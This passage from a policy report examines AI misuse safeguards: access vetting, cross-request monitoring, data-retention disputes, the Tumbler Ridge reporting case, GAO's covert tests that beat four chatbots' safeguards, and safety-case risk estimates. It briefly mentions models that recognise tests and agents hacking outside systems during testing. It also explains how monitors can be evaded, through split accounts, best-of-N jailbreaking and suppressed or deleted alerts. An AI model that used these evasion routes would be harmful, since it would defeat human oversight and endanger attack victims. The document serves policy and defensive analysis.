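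Both developers are subsidising defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and support, and Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Subsidies help a hospital that can't afford the tools, but do little for an applicant the developer has wrongly rejected. Neither developer's arrangement for rejected applicants amounts to an independent appeal. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain what led to it, and Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

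Access also depends on nationality and location. In June, the US government allowed Mythos 5 back into use for more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's plan for academic biology labs accepts only US universities. Attackers can still target organisations in excluded countries, so a hospital there may face AI-assisted attacks without comparable AI tools to defend itself.

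Developers reply that they are widening access as their checks improve. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing covered organisations in more than fifteen countries, and OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September to defend civilian infrastructure. In both cases the company chose the recipients, and defenders elsewhere gained no right to apply.

Identity checks also create records that attackers may want to steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers who breached a contractor may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review disputes about users' ages. Records from trusted access programs could be more useful to a thief because they also identify accounts with looser filters. Developers could reduce this risk by accepting confirmation from a university or employer that has already checked the person, and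 by deleting ID images after verification.

Stored requests from a tester may be more sensitive than a passport, because they can describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep these records in cloud storage that they control, but would still run its automatic safety checks on them.

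## Monitoring use after release

Access checks happen before a customer starts work, and most filters judge one exchange at a time. Neither does much to stop someone who passes the checks and then makes only ordinary-looking requests. To catch that person, a developer has to keep records of requests and compare them over days and across accounts.

### Why single requests reveal so little

Suppose 1 in 100,000 users of a coding model is planning a break-in and splits the work into 20 requests, each 1.5 times as common among intruders as among other users. One such request raises the probability that the user is an intruder to only 1.5 in 100,000, so a filter that checks each request separately would have no reason to block it. But if a monitor evaluates all 20 requests together, and each adds independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The probability that the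 user is an intruder is then about 3%, which is far too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify human review.

If the intruder spreads the requests over ten accounts that the developer can't link, each account contains two requests, and the odds for that account rise by a factor of only 2.25. If the developer deletes every exchange once the model has answered, no evidence builds up.

Treating the requests as independent overstates the evidence. A hired penetration tester would ask many of the same 20 questions, so the later requests add less evidence than the first few. Monitoring can identify a small group of users worth examining, but it often can't distinguish a penetration tester from a thief.

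Some attacks are much easier to detect in a log than in a single prompt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting the same prompt with small changes until one version gets past the safeguards. A filter may classify each variation as harmless, but hundreds of near-copies from one account stand out. Other attacks leave only a fragment in each session. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

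### From logs to human review

Monitoring starts with a log of how the system is used. OpenAI, for example, keeps records of API use for up to 30 days by default, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Investigators can then look for accounts that share a payment card or network address, or that use the same unusual instructions.

Linking a person's requests is harder when they use a model through a deployer's product, because thousands of people's requests arrive under one API key. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a "safety identifier", a code for the end user that the deployer can attach to each request. OpenAI can then follow one person's requests through the deployer's traffic without learning the person's name. A dishonest deployer could defeat this by attaching a new code to every request.

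Nobody could read all of these records, and most users would object if someone tried. Developers therefore use software to summarise them. Anthropic published an early method, Clio, in December 2024. It works like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. A model writes a title and short description for each group, leaving out personal details.
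4. Clio drops groups that contain too few users, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them.
5. Analysts browse the descriptions of the remaining groups.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used prompts with a similar structure to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Clio's minimum group size protects privacy, but it can also hide an attacker who works alone. In Anthropic's newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, software also does the first reading. The system looks for misuse within one customer's traffic and produces alerts.

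The last stage is human review, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes for ChatGPT. Trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, then dismiss the flag, act on a violation or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. OpenAI gives them this context because its automated systems can detect a worrying signal but misjudge the user's intent.

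### The dispute over 30 days of records

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have confidentiality duties that make such records a problem. Many had zero-data-retention contracts, although Anthropic still kept its safety classifiers' results.

Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models when it released Fable 5. From June 9, 2026, it required 30 days of retention for Fable and Mythos on every platform that offered them. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. A company with a zero-retention contract had to turn retention on or use a weaker model. If it sent a request to Fable 5 without retention, it got an error.

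Anthropic argued that it could detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by analysing many requests together. It promised not to train models on the records of these requests. It also promised to let only a small group of approved reviewers see them, and to record each access in a log the reviewers couldn't alter.

The exception to the 30-day limit has since broadened. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said data would be kept longer only if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The current version exempts anything that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged data for up to two years. Anthropic could therefore keep a law firm's privileged documents well beyond 30 days because of a false alarm.

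CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that privacy requirements, including European data protection law, had prevented banks, healthcare providers and legal firms from adopting the models under the rule. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the same concern, according to a headline in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

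On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting its staff read the requests. In the announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI pointed out that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The June rule stayed in force for other subscribers.

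Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The public beta opened on November 23. Anthropic had justified the June rule by arguing that it needed stored data to catch the most sophisticated misuse, so it accepted nearly three months of weaker detection for these customers.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The system moves the records to the customer and leaves the detection to software that Anthropic or a cloud provider runs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec's account of the beta describe the following process:

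1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and chooses the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log.
2. The model answers requests as usual, and the prompts and answers go into that storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.
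4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team retrieves the alert and investigates.

According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), in the last step the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. When people use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in that provider's environment.

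The customer's encryption keys prevent Anthropic's employees from reading the text, but its monitoring software must still read the text to assess it. The customer's privacy therefore depends on the software releasing only alerts. A bank may find this much easier to accept than having a stranger read its files, which some banks could not legally allow.

OpenAI offers several arrangements of its own, which differ mainly in what OpenAI learns when something goes wrong.

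| Arrangement | Where the exchanges are stored | Who may read flagged ones | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention, direct customers | With Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The content of flagged exchanges |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | At least what the customer reports back |
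| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff | The category and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers | The content of flagged exchanges |

Customers can check where their data is stored, but neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge from the announcements how much misuse the monitors catch.

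### When the customer is the criminal

Suppose an extortion gang registers a security consultancy and applies for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that Anthropic confirms each organisation's eligibility and that applying doesn't guarantee access. The check should stop many gangs, but a patient one might pass it or buy a firm that already has access.

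The gang then uses Claude to attack a hospital over several weeks. Filters still block some of its requests, because the new arrangement doesn't change how the model behaves. Eventually the monitor detects a pattern and sends an alert to the gang's own security team, so the gang learns that it should change its methods. The gang can also report that the activity was an authorised test, and Anthropic can accept that explanation without anyone there reading the transcripts.

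Anthropic may have other evidence. Its standard zero retention contracts let it keep classifier results, and its general documentation says it may keep flagged exchanges even under zero retention, but doesn't state whether this second exception applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If it does, Anthropic could check the gang's story; otherwise, the design relies on the gang to investigate itself.

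OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the customer on that basis, so the gang can't simply suppress an alert. But OpenAI may also suspend an innocent customer whose exchanges none of its staff have read. A hospital that wants to appeal may then have to hand over the private records that the system was meant to protect.

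OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read flagged exchanges. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing before the withdrawal. Honest customers need that notice to protect their own clients, but it also gives criminals a chance to stop or move elsewhere.

Anthropic could narrow the gap without reading ordinary traffic. For example, it could receive the category of every severe alert and ask for a signed contract from any customer that keeps dismissing alerts as authorised tests.

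### When a thief has the customer's key

The same design works much better when the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to write malware. The monitor looks for signs of stolen credentials and alerts the bank, which wants to stop the thief. Anthropic may not be able to tell whether a request for malware at three in the morning is a legitimate test, but the bank's security team can find out with one phone call and cancel the key if it isn't.

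When the logs stay in the customer's cloud, monitoring depends on the customer's team reading its alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the alert queue "is now yours to staff". A large bank has people on duty all night, but a small clinic may not open the alert until Monday. Anthropic could automatically freeze an API key that is very likely stolen and let the customer restore it, but a mistaken freeze would stop the customer's own work.

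A thief who has both taken the key and broken into the bank's cloud account is a more serious problem, because he may be able to read or delete the alerts about himself, or copy the stored conversations. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping the logs in a separate account with different administrators.

### Responses short of calling the police

When a developer suspects that an account is being misused, harsher responses should require stronger evidence because they do more damage if the suspicion is wrong. The 3% chance that the user in the earlier example is an intruder justifies closer review but not a ban.

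A warning is a minor inconvenience to an innocent user and may stop a careless one, but a skilled attacker may learn from it what to avoid. As a next step, the developer can limit the account by slowing it, removing a tool or sending risky requests to a weaker model, so that honest work can continue while someone investigates.

Suspension removes a user's access, and OpenAI aims to do this immediately when it finds a bannable offence. It also aims to ban the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If the misuse came through a key stolen from a company, the developer should cancel the key but let the company keep its access, because a full suspension would punish the victim.

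A banned user can sign up with a competitor the same day, and some groups already hold accounts with several developers, so the developer that issued the ban can warn others. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing a malware sample or the address of an attacker's server puts few innocent people at risk. Sharing names is riskier, because one company's mistake could lock someone out of every major model, and an appeal to that company might not undo the other bans. Warnings also don't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model.

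### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious step is to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. Ali reported in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT.

OpenAI has confirmed that it banned one of the shooter's accounts for violent content in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, according to Lee's *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026). A second account stayed active. British Columbia later sued OpenAI in California. The province alleges that the company flagged the shooter's conversations but failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

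These facts point to two weaknesses. The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, a problem that linking accounts is meant to solve. The decision about the police depended on OpenAI's threshold, which TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A person can be dangerous for months without being about to attack, so this threshold can exclude the cases in which police have the most time to act.

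In April 2026, OpenAI published a fuller account of its practice, which is to notify police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk" to others. It described its criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and said that mental health experts help with difficult cases. The criteria still include the word "imminent", so how much changed depends on how reviewers apply it. The province alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

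*B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in September that British Columbia had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out what OpenAI's reviewers read. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, the company had refused to give the province the chat history. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for a separate investigation. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the company asked a court in October to review that order. In the California lawsuits, however, a federal judge has ruled that OpenAI can't keep the shooter's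 conversations secret. Lee reported that the logs were due to become public on December 8, with only narrow redactions. They should help outsiders judge whether a careful reviewer would have called the police in June 2025 or whether the danger is obvious only in hindsight.

### Whether developers should have a duty to report

The case for a legal duty is that the developer may be the only party with the information. A teacher or relative might notice a change in someone's behaviour, but only the developer can read what the person typed to a chatbot. Also, if the decision is left to the company, it has to weigh a stranger's safety against bad publicity and the loss of its users' trust.

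False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 will attempt a serious attack this year. Its reviewers report 40 of those 50 to the police, but also wrongly report 1 in 100,000 of the other users. The police then receive 40 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones. Most of the people falsely reported will have been writing fiction, venting anger or describing thoughts they would never act on.

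Whether that ratio is acceptable depends partly on what the police do next. If an officer checks for earlier complaints and makes a phone call, a real chance to prevent a massacre easily justifies 125 calls. If armed officers raid the house, some of the false reports will get people hurt. A report may also fail to prevent an attack, since the police may find no legal ground to act.

A law that punishes a company for failing to report but not for a mistaken report encourages the company to report anything doubtful. Police could then receive more reports than they can investigate properly. Users who learn of this reporting may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that might have directed them to help. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to police.

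US law already requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the company keeps suspect images for human review even under zero data retention. This duty is much easier to carry out than reporting violent conversations, because the image is itself evidence of a crime and software can match it against known images. A violent conversation may involve no crime, and the reviewer has to predict what its author will do.

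The provider of a global service also has to decide which police force to tell. Governments that treat peaceful protest as a threat to public order could use a broad reporting duty to find dissidents. Anthropic has documented misuse cases in which state bodies used AI to monitor their critics, and a reporting law would let such bodies get this information from providers instead of gathering it themselves.

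These objections are strong against a duty to report every violent conversation but much weaker against a narrow duty. A narrow duty could apply only after a trained person has read the exchange and found a credible plan to kill or seriously injure others, even if the plan has no date or named target. A company that has banned someone for planning an attack has already done most of this review, so reporting the case would require little additional surveillance. The law could protect reviewers who make a reasonable decision, whether or not they report, limit what they hand over, and require companies to publish how many reports they send and how many turn out to be justified.

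## Testing whether safeguards work

A developer can filter requests, vet its customers and monitor their accounts without learning how much crime these measures prevent. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help making a poison, and a filter blocks the request. If he gets the answer an hour later anyway, the filter has delayed him by an hour. Whether it has saved anyone depends on things outside the chatbot, such as whether he could have found the recipe in a library and whether an hour's delay would make him give up.

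It helps to ask separately whether a safeguard triggers, how much effort it takes to defeat, and how much harm it prevents. Testers can answer the first two questions fairly well, but people who call a safeguard "adequate" are usually making a claim about how much harm it prevents.

### What "adequate" requires

A safeguard can be judged adequate only against a stated purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers.

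1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A policy that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from using the model to do so.
2. List the safeguards, including the work that keeps them effective as attackers learn.
3. Gather evidence, partly from outsiders. It can come from red-teaming (paying or asking people to attack the system), from fixed sets of test questions, or from automated attacks.
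4. Plan to repeat the tests, because people will find new ways around the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

No filter prevents all misuse, so the developer has to state how much failure it will accept, unless the law sets a level. The developer might require that a novice who spends a month trying can't get working instructions for a weapon, but accept far more failures from a spam filter.

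The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Testing one safeguard shows where it is weak, while testing the whole system can expose failures in how the parts work together, even when each works properly on its own. Fable's handover of flagged requests to a weaker model is a good candidate for joint testing.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes these as the four most-used platforms. GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards triggered on every platform, refusing requests, removing material or suspending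 the account. The investigators got around them every time, and each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It judged all four viable. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan. The attack might still fail, and GAO couldn't safely verify every step.

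The investigators allowed themselves 24 working hours per platform. They began with ready-made test prompts from published sources, but these failed to get past the safeguards on any of the four platforms, so all four could have passed a test that used only a fixed set of questions.

The companies' own figures show a similar problem. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected to something less harmful. Brinsa adds that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% of the responses were acceptable, but GAO still got its plan, either because the three bad responses were enough or because acceptable ones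 added up to something dangerous. A failure rate per response is a poor measure of protection against one persistent person, who may need only a few failures.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can be defeated. It also objected to how GAO compared the models. The tests covered the spring versions, so they can't show whether the improvements work.

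Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, concluded that the safeguards "didn't work". That fairly describes these four tests, but GAO tested each platform only once. If every attempt had the same chance of success and that chance were below 47%, all four would succeed less than 5% of the time, so determined attempts of this kind probably succeeded fairly often in the spring. The evidence about any single platform is much weaker, because one success in one test is, by the same standard, compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. GAO also did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the platforms.

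A bigger limitation is that GAO may not have measured how much the AI helped. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a wrongdoer's chance of success. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described testing such claims by comparing people who use AI with people who use existing tools such as internet search. GAO's summary of its method mentions no comparison group working without AI, so "weeks or months" is best read as an estimate.

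The tests also couldn't measure what happens after an attacker has a plan. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. That was too late to withhold the plan, but a real attacker might still have needed weeks to prepare, and a prompt call to the police could have stopped him.

### Testing by government institutes

GAO worked in secret, so the companies couldn't prepare, but its investigators could see only what an ordinary customer sees. Government institutes that test with a developer's cooperation can see much more, though the developer then knows about the test.

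Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers prototypes of its safeguards before launch, along with several versions of a model, from unprotected to fully protected. The unprotected version provides a baseline. If it can't answer a dangerous question, the protected version's failure to answer doesn't show that the safeguards work. The government testers found several ways past Claude's protections, including a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access, including models without guardrails and its internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop.

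In the UK institute's test of Fable 5, testers took a few hours to get single answers and about two days to get a series of harmful steps, so a single figure for effort can mislead. If the developer requires that nobody can get one answer about exploiting a software flaw, the safeguards failed within hours. If it requires that nobody can complete a long attack, the test found no failure, but it was too short to establish that the safeguards meet that requirement. Reports of effort should also describe the testers, since professionals are probably faster at breaking models than most criminals.

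More developers have agreed to these tests. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models so that it can assess their abilities and security risks before public release, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. These agreements are separate from any power a regulator may have to demand the same evidence.

Testing can itself cause harm. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK institute was building new controls on when agents can reach the internet during its cybersecurity tests, and adding live monitoring to detect and block any agent that starts attacking outside systems. An institute that tests unprotected models needs its own safeguards because it has asked the developer to remove theirs.

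### A safety case for misuse

A developer that knows its safeguards take two days to defeat must still decide whether that is enough to release the system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through this decision for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument of the kind that makers of self-driving cars use.

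A developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks the ability to help a wrongdoer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary model is too capable for that argument, so their safety case depends on the model's safeguards. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold, T, which might be a number of expected deaths per year. That claim follows only if several smaller claims hold.

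| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
| The requests in the test resemble those that such novices would make | Experts' judgement |
| The test doesn't make the released safeguards look stronger than they are | A comparison of the tested and released versions |
| The testers are more capable than the novices and have as much reason to succeed | Hiring for skill, and large payments for successful attacks |
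| The model behaves in the test as it will in use | Arguments that it has neither the motive nor the ability to fake its behaviour |
| The developer hasn't overestimated how much a ban slows people down | A separate test in which people try to get around bans |
| The developer will correct the system within a month if risk approaches T | Written procedures |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Procedures, and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them |

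Much of this evidence is expert judgement, but critics can still use the table to challenge one row at a time. For example, recent models more often show signs of recognising a test, so the claim about their behaviour in tests is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

The case also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It excludes state espionage groups and organised extortion gangs, which account for many of the misuse cases Anthropic has published. Clymer and colleagues add that the method works badly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because the developer then has little time to react.

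Tests of safeguards mainly measure how much effort it takes to get past them. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get and how long they spend. A tester whose account was banned would stop producing data, so the developer leaves the account open, tells the tester when a ban would have happened, and adds the time it would have taken to get around the ban.

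The developer then estimates the risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the project, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The expected yearly damage is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards reduce it by causing delay. Suppose a project needs answers to 100 requests, and a novice with an unprotected model gets ten answers a day, finishing in ten days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 that he would otherwise have had on day 10. The safeguards prevent harm to the extent that people give up before then.

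By this reasoning, GAO's results suggest that the spring versions' safeguards were weak. The investigators spent less than 12 hours on each platform, including the time spent defeating the safeguards. If the same research takes weeks or months by hand, the safeguards delay a wrongdoer by far less time than the AI saves. This applies only to planning, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and act. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

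In Clymer and colleagues' argument, the developer keeps checking the safeguards after release. Testers continue to attack the system. The developer also pays outsiders who report ways around the safeguards, and searches the black market for such methods. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely shared online. They also call the one-month limit arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

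In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK institute, which helped to write the paper, presents this approach as one of several. A developer could also argue that society can withstand the misuse, for example because power grid operators have strengthened their defences.

### An uplift calculation

A simpler calculation leaves out time and shows which numbers the argument depends on. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 0.5% succeed, and with unrestricted AI help, 2% do. Safeguards deny that help to 90% of the attackers, who then succeed at the 0.5% rate.

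| Situation | Calculation | Successes a year | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1,000 × 0.5% | 5 | – |
| AI without safeguards | 1,000 × 2% | 20 | 15 |
| AI with safeguards | 900 × 0.5% + 100 × 2% | 6.5 | 1.5 |

If N is the number of people who try, d the share denied help, p₀ the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, then

added successes = N × (1 − d) × (p₁ − p₀)

The developer can measure d best, by red-teaming, though testers may be more or less persistent than criminals. N is mostly a guess, because the police know about some of the people who tried and were caught, but not about those who gave up. p₀ is also uncertain, because successful attacks are visible and many failures aren't.

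Researchers can partly measure p₁ − p₀ by giving AI to one group of volunteers and only the internet to another. With success rates this low, the experiment would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.5% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers also can't let volunteers carry out real attacks. For both reasons, they use harmless substitute tasks at which more people succeed, and someone then has to guess how success at the substitute relates to success at a real attack.

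Even a correct figure of 90% for d can mislead, because the 10% who get through are likely to be the most persistent and skilled. Suppose their success rate is 1.5% without AI and 5% with it, while the averages for all 1,000 people stay the same. AI then adds 100 × 3.5%, or 3.5 successes a year. The safeguards deny help to 90% of people but prevent only about 77% of the added harm.

### The objection that the numbers are too precise

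A figure such as 1.5 added attacks a year is less precise than it looks, because its most important inputs are guesses. Suppose the developer can only estimate that 100 to 10,000 people attempt an attack each year, that AI raises their success rate by 0.5 to 3 percentage points, and that the safeguards deny help to 70% to 95% of them. The number of added successes could then be from 0.025 to 90 a year. A developer under pressure to release its model could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing inputs that sound reasonable.

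Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A company that releases an AI model has to judge, at least implicitly, how many people will misuse it and how much it will help them. Writing those estimates down lets critics dispute them. Clymer and colleagues also suggest choosing pessimistic inputs, but warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

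The reply works better for comparing safeguards than for estimating total added successes. Raising d from 90% to 95% halves the added successes whether 100 people try or 10,000, provided the safeguards don't change who gets through. A developer can therefore choose between two safeguards without knowing N, but needs the total to claim that the risk is below a fixed threshold. If the threshold in this example is one added success a year, a range from 0.025 to 90 is too wide to show whether the system meets it.

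Even if red-teaming established d exactly, the highest estimate in that range would still be 600 times the lowest, because most of the uncertainty is about how many people try and how much AI helps them.

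## Writing safeguards into law

When estimates of risk vary this much, a company that sets its own threshold can usually find a reason to release its model. A law can limit the company's freedom to do so. Most of the outsiders in the earlier cases were probably breaking the law already, so another ban on fraud or hacking would add little. It is harder to decide what the law should require of the companies whose systems these outsiders use.

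### Four ways to write the duty

A legislature can require a company to take specific measures, achieve a set result, publish a plan and follow it, or take reasonable steps against harm under a general duty of care. The aim might be, for example, to stop thieves from using stolen API keys, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

| Form | What the law might require | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
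| Named measure | Replace every key at least every seven days | A thief who can steal one key may be able to steal the next |
| Result | Cut off a stolen key within 24 hours of its first misuse | Nobody counts the thefts that the company fails to notice |
| Binding plan | Publish a plan for dealing with stolen keys, and follow it | The company may promise to replace keys once a year |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to keep outsiders from using customers' keys | The company may learn what was reasonable only after a theft |

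*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles. Specific rules give companies more certainty about what they must do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" adapt better, and they suit cases in which the regulator isn't sure what conduct would work best.

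A named measure is close to a pure rule, and a duty of care is close to a pure principle. A required result can fall anywhere between them, since "adequate security" is a principle and "block 95% of the attacks in this test" is a rule. With a binding plan, the legislature sets the principle and the company writes its own rules.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as regulators gain expertise. They base this on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safeguards but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

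The paper is about developers of the most capable models, and its assumptions fit the letting agency with a payment agent much less well. The agency has no legal department to interpret a principle, and it isn't going to invent new safeguards. Security engineers were using some of the safeguards it needs, such as least privilege and spending limits, long before language models existed. The case for principles over rules is therefore strongest for large developers and weakest for ordinary businesses that use agents.

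### Naming the measures

The effectiveness of a law that requires specific measures depends on how well those measures work. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models to refuse harmful requests. But refusal training made little difference in Anthropic's test with prompts written to defeat safeguards, so a developer could obey the rule and gain very little protection against such prompts.

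Measures named in a law can also become obsolete quickly. In June 2026, a legislature might reasonably have copied Anthropic's new policy and required developers to keep customers' prompts for 30 days. By September, Anthropic had designed a system that leaves those records with the customer. Such a law would have prohibited that system.

Writing a safeguard into law works better when the technique is mature and an inspector can easily check it. A rule requiring every payment agent to have a cap on total spending would probably still make sense in ten years.

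Lawmakers can also require an activity without specifying the method. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, using standard protocols that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release and use. Because the law doesn't fix the methods, it can keep up with new techniques, but someone still has to write the protocols.

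Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice that the Commission's AI Office arranged for these developers. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every such developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that these categories cover many kinds of misuse, including large-scale scams and coordinated disinformation.

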